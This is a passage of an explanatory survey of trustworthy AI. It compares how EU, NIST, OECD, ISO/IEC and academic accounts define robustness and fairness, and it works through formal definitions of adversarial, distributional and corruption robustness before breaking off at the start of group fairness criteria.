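# Robustness and fairness as components of trustworthy AI: definitions, requirements and open research questions

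## What is trustworthy AI, and what do the main accounts include in it?

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people can reasonably rely on because it meets a stated set of requirements. The requirements differ between accounts, but nearly all include robustness and fairness, alongside others such as transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Roughly, a robust system maintains its performance when conditions change in a specified way, and a fair one does not treat people or groups differently without good reason.

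The term "trustworthy AI" grew out of "trustworthy computing". In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing traces the foundations of trustworthy computing to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the US National Academies. The National Science Foundation funded a series of research programmes from 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on the importance of trustworthy products. Two decades of that work produced a list of six properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. Wing adds robustness and fairness as separate properties for AI, because AI systems have turned out to be brittle and unfair. Graffiti on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to fail to recognise it, and a little noise added to a picture of a harmless skin lesion caused another system to classify it as malignant.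 Risk-assessment tools in US courts showed bias against Black people, and corporate recruiting tools showed bias against women.

### Models, data and errors

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples, called the training data. Developers hold back further examples, called the test data, and measure the model's performance on them, because a good score on examples it has already fitted would show little. Wing uses the term unseen data for everything the model processes after that, and developers build the model to perform well on this data. Test scores predict that performance only as far as the test data resemble the conditions in which people use the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use. An AI system usually includes more than its model.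 In a self-driving car, for example, the model that recognises objects is one part among many.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. In an invented example, a lender uses one to predict which loan applicants will default. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 default, so the base rate, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 20%. The classifier flags 250 applicants, of whom 150 default (true positives) and 100 repay (false positives). Of the 750 it does not flag, 50 default (false negatives) and 700 repay (true negatives). "Positive" means only that the classifier reports the outcome it looks for, so a positive result can be very bad for the applicant.

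The classifier in this example is right 850 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 85%, but a rule that flags nobody would score 80%. For this reason, people who study errors prefer separate rates for each type of error. The false positive rate is 100 out of the 800 who would have repaid, or 12.5%, and the false negative rate is 50 out of the 200 who default, or 25%. The two errors also affect different people, since a false positive denies a reliable applicant a loan and a false negative loses the lender money.

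A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which law or ethics restricts differential treatment. Many disputes about fairness start when someone splits the four counts above by a protected attribute and finds that the groups differ. Base rates also often differ between groups, which makes it harder to define equal treatment.

The skin-lesion case is a false positive that someone caused with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce text instead of class labels, but the same counts apply once someone has decided which answers to score as right. An employer who asks a chatbot to sort job applications is using it as a classifier.

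### Where each account puts robustness and fairness

The best-known account of trustworthy AI comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group of 52 members that the European Commission set up in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, describes how the guidelines were drafted. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Many national and international bodies had already issued ethical principles for AI by then. The group's task was to turn principles into steps that a developer could take, so it wrote the guidelines in layers, from abstract to concrete.

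The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Seven requirements are derived from these principles, and a list of self-assessment questions from the requirements. The list was revised after a trial with practitioners and published in final form in July 2020.

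Robustness therefore appears twice, with slightly different meanings. As a pillar, it has a technical and a social side, because even well-meant systems can do unintended harm. As a requirement, "technical robustness and safety" covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Fairness also appears twice, as a principle and in the requirement "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", which covers avoiding unfair bias, accessibility for people with disabilities, and the participation of those whom a system affects. Comparing error rates between groups addresses only the first of these.

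The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arranges the same material differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is now being revised, sets out seven characteristics. The first, "valid and reliable", is the base for five others: safety; security and resilience; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness ("fair – with harmful bias managed"). The seventh, accountability and transparency, relates to all the others.

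NIST places robustness inside the base, next to accuracy, instead of giving it a separate heading, and warns that the two can conflict. A robust system should perform steadily under expected use and also keep harm to people low in settings nobody planned for. NIST puts adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", so what a machine-learning researcher would call robustness is spread over two of the seven characteristics. A team that assigned one characteristic to each department could easily divide the work on robustness between two departments.

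According to NIST, a system can be free of the harmful biases it was checked for and still be unfair. For example, its predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups, but people with disabilities may be unable to use it. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can arise without prejudice or intent. Systemic bias is present in institutions and society as well as in data. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people read and use a system's output.

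The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. It contains five principles. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. Fairness is listed with dignity, privacy, social justice and labour rights under the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* records that this principle was headed "Human centered values and fairness" before the 2024 revision; fairness is now one item in a longer heading. The recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the updated principles,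 including the European Union, in *Evolving with innovation*.

International standards bodies started with a general definition of trustworthiness that applies to any product or service. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), a joint document of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The relevant characteristics depend on the context. The document lists fifteen examples, from accountability to usability, which include robustness but not fairness.

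The standards bodies do include fairness, though not consistently. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the general AI vocabulary published in the same month, has a clause on trustworthiness with separate headings for "AI robustness" and "AI bias and fairness". Yet the examples attached to its definition of trustworthiness include neither. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces that definition in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page meant to help keep the group's terms consistent across twenty documents. The matrix has a row for robustness and a row for bias but none for fairness. The definitions of robustness also differ. The general AI vocabulary requires a robust system to keep its level of performance under "any circumstances", which no system could do, while the trustworthiness vocabulary requires this only under "a variety of circumstances".

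Researchers' lists are more similar to one another. Wing starts with the six properties of trustworthy computing and adds seven for AI, including robustness and fairness, and leaves room for others "yet to be identified". She phrases each as a question, such as how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input (robustness) and whether the outcomes are unbiased (fairness).

Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, reviewed earlier frameworks and settled on six requirements: fairness and non-discrimination, robustness and accuracy, human agency and oversight, transparency and explainability, privacy and security, and accountability. They group these under the Expert Group's four principles, where robustness falls under the prevention of harm and fairness is its own principle. They treat safety and sustainability, which other accounts list separately,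 as underpinning all six requirements. Their review draws on 183 publications, including 47 on transparency and explainability, 35 on fairness, and only 21 on robustness and accuracy. These counts do not measure the size of each field, because the team screened the hundred most relevant abstracts per requirement and excluded highly specialised work, which probably removed many papers on robustness.

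| Account | Components | Robustness | Fairness | How the components relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, published by the European Commission | 3 pillars, 4 principles, 7 requirements | A pillar; also a requirement, with safety | A principle; also a requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Equal in importance, mutually supporting |
| NIST | 7 characteristics | Inside "valid and reliable"; attacks fall under "secure and resilient" | A characteristic of its own | One necessary base; the whole is as strong as its weakest part |
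| OECD | 5 principles | With security and safety | Inside the principle on rule of law and human rights | Complementary, to be taken as a whole |
| ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary | Open list, 15 examples | Among the examples | Not among the examples | Context decides which apply |
| Wing | 13 properties, list left open | A property | A property | Overlapping, with trade-offs |
| Kowald and colleagues | 4 principles, 6 requirements | With accuracy, under prevention of harm | With non-discrimination, under fairness | Six requirements side by side |

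### How the structure of an account shapes the research

The accounts agree fairly well on which properties trustworthy AI includes, but much less on how those properties relate. This disagreement matters because how the properties relate determines which questions there are to research. Wing's example of a recruiting tool illustrates this. A company trains a model on one population of applicants to decide whom to interview, then uses it on applicants in later years.

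The Expert Group holds that its seven requirements are equally important and support one another, and it sets no order of priority among them. If making the recruiting tool fairer also makes it easier to manipulate, the company must weigh fairness against robustness in context and be able to justify its choice, since the group treats trade-offs as part of accountability. This view leaves practical questions open, such as which steps in design and testing serve several requirements at once, how an organisation should record a conflict it could not resolve, and who should have a say in it. The claim that the requirements support one another can also be tested. A technique for robustness may not help fairness, and if such techniques regularly hurt it, the claim would need correcting.

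NIST treats validity and reliability, which include robustness, as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. This implies, though NIST's own text does not go this far, that if the recruiting tool's behaviour changes when the applicants change, a finding that it treated men and women alike on last year's test data is weak evidence that it does so this year. Under NIST's ordering, whether fairness survives such changes is therefore one of the most important things to find out, whereas a flat list would give that question no special priority.

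Validity and fairness overlap, though. NIST says that accuracy measurements may report results separately for different segments of the data. If a tool makes most of its mistakes on one group of applicants, it has a validity problem for that group as well as a fairness problem, and the same measurement is relevant to both.

NIST also claims that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, this means rating a system by its lowest-scoring characteristic. Improving the strongest characteristic then adds nothing, and any trade-off that lowers the weakest one is a loss, however much it improves the others. But NIST says organisations have to balance the characteristics, that they rarely all apply, and that some matter more than others in a given situation. These ideas are compatible only if somebody first decides which characteristics count in a setting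 and how to compare a score for privacy with a score for fairness. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It adds that analysis can reveal how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, since that depends on the values at stake. Without a common scale, the weakest-link rule is closer to a warning than a method, though it is a sound warning against excusing an unfair system because it is secure.

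Wing's approach differs from both in kind. She borrows from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove that a program has a property instead of testing it case by case. The traditional task has the form

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is a program, and P might be the property that its parallel processes never end up blocking one another. Often the proof needs assumptions about the surroundings, so researchers add an environment E and write E, M ⊨ P. For machine learning, M becomes the trained model and P becomes a property such as robustness or fairness. Wing then proposes to make the data explicit:

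D, M ⊨ P

In words: given these assumptions about the data, this model has this property.

The researcher has to specify D, the data for which the property should hold. A conventional proof covers all inputs, or all possible runs of a program, but nobody wants that for a learned model, which its makers built for certain kinds of data. For robustness, one could take all alterations of an input below a certain size. Wing finds it more interesting to take alterations that mean something for the task, such as rotating or darkening a photograph. For fairness, one would want the recruiting tool to be fair on the data at hand and on all future data that are "similar" in some precise sense. The two properties therefore have more in common than the lists suggest, since fairness on future applicants, like robustness, is a claim that something stays the same across a stated set of changes.

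This framing raises questions that neither the Expert Group nor NIST would have reason to ask. Does more training data make a model fairer or more robust, or does it make no difference? When ordinary software fails verification, the result is a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong. What would count as a counterexample to fairness, and how would a developer use it to repair the model? If one part of a system is fair or robust, is the whole system? Could developers build in fairness or robustness during training and skip verification afterwards?

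Wing acknowledges a central difficulty with this approach. Specifying unseen data requires assumptions about them, and these may well be the same assumptions used to build the model. A proof would then verify the model only against its makers' own assumptions about the world. She suggests either checking the data specification separately with statistical tools or starting with a specification small enough for a person to inspect and refining it in rounds. Either might reduce the problem, but neither removes the need for assumptions. Verification also covers only properties that someone can formalise, and Wing doubts that transparency or ethics can ever be fully formalised.

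Kowald and colleagues instead separate technical requirements such as robustness, which evaluators may be able to assess with established metrics and tests, from human-centred requirements, which call for ethical, legal and cultural judgment. This distinction is partly right, but Wing's discussion of tasks suggests that robustness requires judgment too. A system that finds cars on the road should recognise a car despite a dent in its door, while a quality-control system in a car factory should detect the dent. Which changes a model should ignore depends on what the system is for, and someone has to decide that before a metric can be chosen. This decision is usually less contested than deciding what a fair interview policy is.

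The survey's list of five problems that cut across all six requirements fits this reading. It includes conceptual clarity and dependence on context, along with the need for work across disciplines, the way systems change over time, and the shortage of studies in real settings. Change over time affects the recruiting tool most directly, because a system that passed its checks at release may fail them a year later.

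### Objections to the concept

Some critics think that the lists are beside the point because trustworthy AI cannot exist. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reviews the main philosophical accounts of trust. Some require the trusted party to have certain feelings towards the person who trusts, and others require that the trusted party can be held responsible. Ryan argues that AI systems meet neither condition. They can satisfy a thinner account, on which trusting something just means judging that it will perform, but he considers this mere reliance. Joanna Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a governance perspective. She argues that trust is a relation between peers, whereas AI is a product whose makers and sellers should be held accountable. Both worry that if people treat a machine as the thing that deserves or betrays trust, they may overlook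 its makers' responsibility.

One reply accepts the premise but denies that it affects the definitions. ISO/IEC describes trustworthiness as meeting expectations verifiably, which requires neither feelings nor responsibility, and a bridge can do it. Another reply is that the Expert Group's three pillars, in Smuha's summary, apply to the actors and processes involved in AI systems, including the people whom Bryson wants to hold responsible. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that artefacts can be trustworthy in their own right, by meeting the obligations that come with their function.

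The first two replies seem enough for most purposes. If "trustworthy" means fit to rely on in stated respects, then Ryan's argument changes only the name of trustworthy AI, not its components. Bryson's worry about responsibility would still apply under a new name, because a company can evade responsibility by pointing to a certificate of reliability just as easily as to a certificate of trustworthiness.

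Other critics questioned whose interests the label serves. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the Expert Group, published *Ethics washing made in Europe* in 2019, the year the guidelines came out. He called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry, and reported that a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, had been reduced during drafting to a list of critical concerns. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi also sat on the group, was milder in *Laying down the law on AI* (2019). It supported the aims of the guidelines and credited the group with basing its principles on fundamental rights, which should make a later move to binding law easier. But it objected that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society, and that the guidelines name lawfulness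 as a pillar but do not cover it. Access Now feared that without enforcement and red lines, trustworthy AI could become "an empty brand name".

Access Now also objects, on robustness, that technology companies like to present harmful uses of their algorithms as hacks or bugs. It argues that in many cases the features that make an algorithm profitable under an advertising business model also invite abuse. A purely technical notion of robustness does not cover this problem, because the system performs exactly as its owners intend. The objection makes sense only if robustness includes the social side of the Expert Group's pillar.

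The group had anticipated the charge of window-dressing. Smuha writes that it meant the assessment list to go beyond another set of principles, so that signing up to voluntary guidelines would not become an "empty PR-exercise". The list answers the charge only in part, because its practical questions make it harder to adopt the label without doing any work, but a company that answers them badly, or not at all, faces no penalty. It also doesn't address Metzinger's point about red lines. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a better answer because it is binding and bans some uses of AI outright.

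Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that EU lawmakers conflated the trustworthiness of a system with the acceptability of its risks. Regulators and assessors judge whether risks are acceptable, but whether citizens trust a system, and have good reason to, depends on much else, including their confidence in the institution that uses it. On this view, lawmakers who treat a system as trustworthy because its risks are judged acceptable promise more trust than regulation can deliver.

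Acceptable risk is defensible as the Act's legal standard, because the law has to draw a line somewhere and an inspector can at least check this one. It is less convincing as an account of what "trustworthy" means, and the difference is easiest to see with fairness. If a system's errors are rare overall but fall mostly on one small group, a regulator looking at the total may find the risk acceptable, while members of that group may still have good reason not to rely on the system.

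## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust?

Robustness is always relative to a specific set of changes, but in everyday speech people leave these out and call a coffee machine robust if it rarely breaks. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, that this usage is too vague for machine learning. A model that reads chest X-rays may cope well with blurry images but badly with images from another hospital, so any claim that it is robust has to specify the change.

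Freiesleben and Grote ask for four things. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

for every m in the domain: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here m is one possible state of the modifier. The expression do(M) = m, from the study of causation, means that someone sets M to m. The function d measures how far the target then lies from its original value, and α is the tolerance. The target must be such that it would stay stable if someone made the change, whether or not anyone does. To test a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, a hospital might choose accuracy as the target, the X-ray machine as the modifier, its own five machines as the domain, and a loss of two percentage points as the tolerance.

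Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the choice of target. A lending rule that flags nobody makes perfectly robust predictions, because no change to an application will alter them. Its accuracy, however, is not robust to a change in the base rate. If the share of applicants who default rises from 20% to 35%, accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. The rule is useless at either rate, which is why Freiesleben and Grote think robustness is worth analysing only in models that already perform well under ordinary conditions.

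The meaning of "robust" also depends on which problem a system has to cope with. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026), a review of health applications, uses the word for systems that cope with a missing sensor, with inconsistent labels (one participant writes "typing" where another writes "studying"), and with rare diseases that hardly appear in the training data. A missing sensor changes the input to a trained model, whereas the other two problems affect its training data. Testing a hospital's system with a sensor switched off therefore does not show how well it copes with inconsistent labels.

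The domain needs limits because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, every model performs worse under some conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) uses the same unlimited definition as the general AI vocabulary, but it recommends a more sensible procedure, in which testers restore the limits by first stating their robustness goals and choosing metrics. Limits on robustness also matter for trustworthiness, which plausibly implies robustness, as Hornischer (2026) notes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*.

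Machine-learning researchers mostly use three formal definitions. Each fixes the target and the modifier in its own way, and each leaves something out.

### The worst small change to an input

Research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who may alter each input slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measure the damage as

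E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An input x might be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. These pairs come from a distribution D, and E is the average over D. θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. The attacker can add any change δ from the set S to the input, and picks the one that makes the loss largest. Developers who want a robust model look for the θ that makes the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

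Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for each input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines adversarial robustness with the worst case outside the average. Read literally, this definition requires the attacker to use the same change on all images, which is a much weaker threat.

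S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some small amount ε. Mądry and colleagues chose this set as a rough approximation of the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and they call for better ones. A photograph turned by a few degrees still looks the same, but many of its pixels change a great deal, so the rotation falls outside S. The formula also assumes that y remains the correct label after the change, which is false if ε is large enough for a change to turn a 3 into an 8. The formula does not cover the hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

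For a single input, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) defines pointwise robustness as the smallest ε at which the prediction stops being robust. This number is hard to compute for most models, but for a linear model it takes one division.

### A worked example

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, and flags a case when the score is above zero. If every input rises by 0.1, each one adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, for a total of 0.5. Changes that might go unnoticed in any one input can therefore together determine whether the model flags the case.

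In general, let the weights be w₁ to wₙ and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. The attacker does best by moving every input the full distance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then moves by

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, called the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. In the example it is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Now let s be the margin, meaning the distance between the score and the threshold. The attacker cannot alter the prediction as long as ε‖w‖₁ is smaller than s, or

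ε < s / ‖w‖₁

A case with a margin of 0.3 tolerates any change below 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 per input, and one with a margin of 0.5 tolerates any change below 0.1. With 10,000 inputs of the same weight, a margin of 0.3 would tolerate only changes below 0.0006. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this reasoning to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to fool, because the effects of the changes add up across inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same.

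Random changes do far less harm because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 inputs moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the average effect on the score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.05 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried their method on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting the pixels by a quarter of their range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

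The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. An attacker who can alter only one input in the example has to move it by 6 to shift the score by 0.3. The same prediction tolerates a change of 0.06 or of 6, depending on how many inputs the attacker can alter. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it comes with a measure of size.

The derivation is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to happen, but *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) lists this as one of many proposed explanations, alongside others based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. According to Freiesleben and Grote, the dominant view in recent research is that models learn every pattern that helps them predict, including patterns people cannot make sense of, which attackers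 exploit.

### The worst population

The hospital in the earlier example probably worries less about attackers than about new patients. The formal definition for this case, distributional robustness, replaces the worst change to an input with the worst distribution of data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state it as

max over Q ∈ U of [ E over (x, y) ~ Q of L(θ, x, y) ]

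The uncertainty set U contains every distribution that the model might be used on and that the developers want to prepare for, and Q is any one of these. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss under any Q in U. Adversarial robustness is the special case in which U contains every distribution produced by altering each input by some change in S.

Everything depends on U. If developers include every distribution within some distance of the training data, they protect the model against many kinds of shift, but they may also end up preparing it for worst cases that will never happen. Sagawa and colleagues instead divide the data into known groups and let U contain every possible mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the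 highest loss, and one only needs to look at

max over g of [ E over (x, y) ~ P_g of L(θ, x, y) ]

where P_g is the distribution of the data in group g.

A model's accuracy on its worst group can be much lower than its average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Another model, which classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, reached 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

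The group version protects only the groups defined in advance, and developers need to know which group each training example belongs to. It also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. If photographers next year prefer to shoot waterbirds at dusk, the images within a group will change even if the proportions of the groups don't. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by considering a set of distributions close to each group's own, so developers again have to choose a distance. Because the loss under each Q is an average, a model can do well by this measure and still fail badly on particular people.

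### The average over a list

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a less demanding measure, corruption robustness:

E over c ~ C of [ P over (x, y) ~ D that f(c(x)) = y ]

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption such as fog or blur, and C is a list of corruptions with a probability for each. P is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label y after the corruption, and E averages this probability over C. The corruptions do not depend on the model being tested. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a standard collection of photographs. The same formula works for a list of environments, such as hospitals or countries.

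An average can hide a serious failure. A model that is 90% accurate under fourteen corruptions and 30% accurate in fog averages 86%. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition, one bad state within the domain is enough to make a target non-robust, so a good average counts as robustness only if the average itself is the target. Choosing the average as the target may be reasonable for a photo-sorting app, but it is hard to justify for a car.

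The weights are also open to question. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the probabilities in C to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights all 15 types equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that some corruptions overlap, meaning that models that resist one tend to resist the other. A benchmark that includes several overlapping corruptions therefore gives extra weight to much the same ability.

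A fixed list of distortions also goes out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that developers now train vision models on huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may show only that the model has seen such images before. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. These distortions are more novel but less realistic, since few users will ever submit such a mosaic. LAION-C is thus better evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar images in general than of how it will perform in a particular job.

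### Robustness and its near relations

All three measures rely on accuracy or loss, so it is easy to confuse a robust model with an accurate one. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the later ResNet-50. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and errors on corrupted images fell as well. But the additional errors caused by the corruptions hardly decreased, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall.

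Suppose model A falls from 95% accuracy on clean images to 75% on corrupted ones, and model B from 80% to 72%. B is more robust by the usual definition because its accuracy drops less, yet almost anyone would rather use A. It therefore seems best to report both accuracy and the size of the drop. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification at all.

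Generalisation is harder to separate from robustness. In the usual technical sense, a model generalises if it performs well on new data from the same distribution as its training data. Freiesleben and Grote consider this necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because it involves no change in conditions. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", but this conflicts with their view mostly in terminology. Weak robustness there means roughly that average losses on test and training samples are similar, with no shift in the distribution.

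NIST treats "robustness or generalizability" as a single item, by which it means performance beyond the training conditions. That is much closer to robustness than to generalizability. Freiesleben and Grote still prefer to use separate terms, because saying that a model generalises beyond its training distribution doesn't specify which other distributions are meant or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

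The skin-lesion classifier from the previous section can serve to separate the remaining terms, mostly along the lines of NIST's definitions:

- It is reliable if it works as required for, say, a year with the camera that its makers specified.
- It is robust to a change of camera if it performs about as well with a different one.
- It is resilient if the clinic can get it back to normal after a server failure.
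- It is secure if outsiders can't tamper with the images or steal the model. Theft breaches security even though every diagnosis stays the same.
- Its results are reproducible if another team that repeats the procedure obtains them again.

Official definitions of robustness differ in what they include. In the European Commission's guidelines, the Expert Group's requirement of "technical robustness and safety" includes accuracy, so a system can fall short of it by being inaccurate under ordinary conditions. The requirement also includes a fallback plan, which determines what happens once stability has failed and so isn't itself a form of stability. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome" adverse conditions, and "overcome" extends the definition to resilience.

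NIST also extends robustness to settings that nobody planned for, where the aim is to limit harm rather than maintain performance. By Freiesleben and Grote's standard, a tester can't check this requirement as it stands, because nobody can list the changes in advance. A self-driving car that pulls over in a sandstorm has stopped performing its task but has kept people safe. It is reasonable to want this from a car, but a test of accuracy under changed conditions would count it as a failure.

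The word "performance" can mislead because in software engineering it usually means speed and efficiency, as the software-architecture project arc42 explains in its entry on robustness. The ISO/IEC quality standard quoted there therefore refers to maintaining "functional correctness". A draft ISO/IEC standard also defines "stability" as output that does not change under specified perturbations of the input. The distinction between stability and correctness is useful because a stable system may keep giving the same wrong answer.

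### Randomness in training

Most work on robustness studies how a finished model responds when its inputs change. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, study variation that arises earlier, during training. Training involves chance, for example in the starting values of the model's internal numbers and the order in which it processes the data. A number called the seed controls this randomness. Two runs with identical data and settings but different seeds produce different models, and sometimes one performs much worse. Coakley and Gundersen call performance robust when it varies little between seeds.

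One study covered 186 experiments with 100 random seeds each, or 18,600 training runs, on models that classify images or forecast time series such as electricity prices. Earlier studies typically used three to ten seeds, too few to reveal rare bad outcomes. Average performance was a poor guide to robustness, since the two were only moderately correlated among the forecasting models and uncorrelated among the image classifiers. The forecasting models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers.

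In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier here is the seed, and robustness is a property of the training procedure rather than of any one model. A clinic that uses a single finished model will never experience the variation between seeds directly, but it matters when the supplier retrains the model or when the supplier's evidence comes from a lucky run. Fixing the seed can make a result reproducible, but another seed might still give a much worse model.

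Overall accuracy can also hide part of the variation, because two runs with similar overall accuracy may make mistakes on different cases. Coakley and Gundersen cite work by Pham and colleagues, who found that differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

### What changes for language models

The formal definitions above were developed for classifiers, and two of their assumptions fail for large language models. One is that there is a natural way to measure the distance between inputs. This holds for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but words can't change by small amounts. Counting altered words or letters doesn't help much, because small edits can reverse the meaning. A patient who asks which medicines "can" be taken with alcohol needs the opposite answer from one who asks which "can't".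 A patient who mentions plans for a few beers and asks which pills are still fine needs the same answer as the first, even though their questions share almost no words.

The set S of allowed changes therefore has to consist of prompts with the same meaning, and someone has to judge which prompts qualify. Images raise a similar problem because the limit on pixel changes is only a proxy for what people see, but that proxy is at least a number. Corruption robustness transfers more easily because it needs only a list of changes, such as common typing errors or different prompt layouts. Group robustness also transfers, with groups such as speakers of different languages.

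The other assumption is that testers can tell whether performance has stayed the same. They can compare a classifier's labels, but chatbot answers are harder to compare. Two answers can both be right even if every sentence differs, while a one-digit difference in a dose can be dangerous. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty in *Position* when they extend a fairness requirement to language models. They write that if someone replaces "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter, the model should produce "semantically equivalent" text, apart from differences that the task justifies. A robustness test on reworded prompts needs the same kind of judgment, and the inconsistency of the person or model making it becomes part of the measurement.

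Chatbots also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of attempts, one wrong answer after a rewording is very weak evidence that the wording matters. To find out whether it does, testers have to run both the original and the reworded prompt many times and compare the success rates.

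## What does it mean for an AI system to be fair?

A claim that an AI system is fair must specify a comparison, just as a claim that it is robust must specify what change it is robust to. Someone has to decide which people to compare, by what measure, and how large a difference to accept. Group fairness compares a statistic, such as an error rate, between groups such as men and women. Other definitions compare how the system treats two individuals, or how it treats one person with how it would treat them if they belonged to a different group.

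One approach to fairness is to delete the protected attribute from the data instead of comparing outcomes across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other data often reveal the attribute. For example, a lender that never records race may still have applicants' postcodes, which can indicate race.

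### Comparing groups

The group criteria all use the four counts from the lending example. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would default and Y = 0 if not, let Ŷ = 1 if the classifier flags the applicant, and let A be the applicant's group, a or b.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

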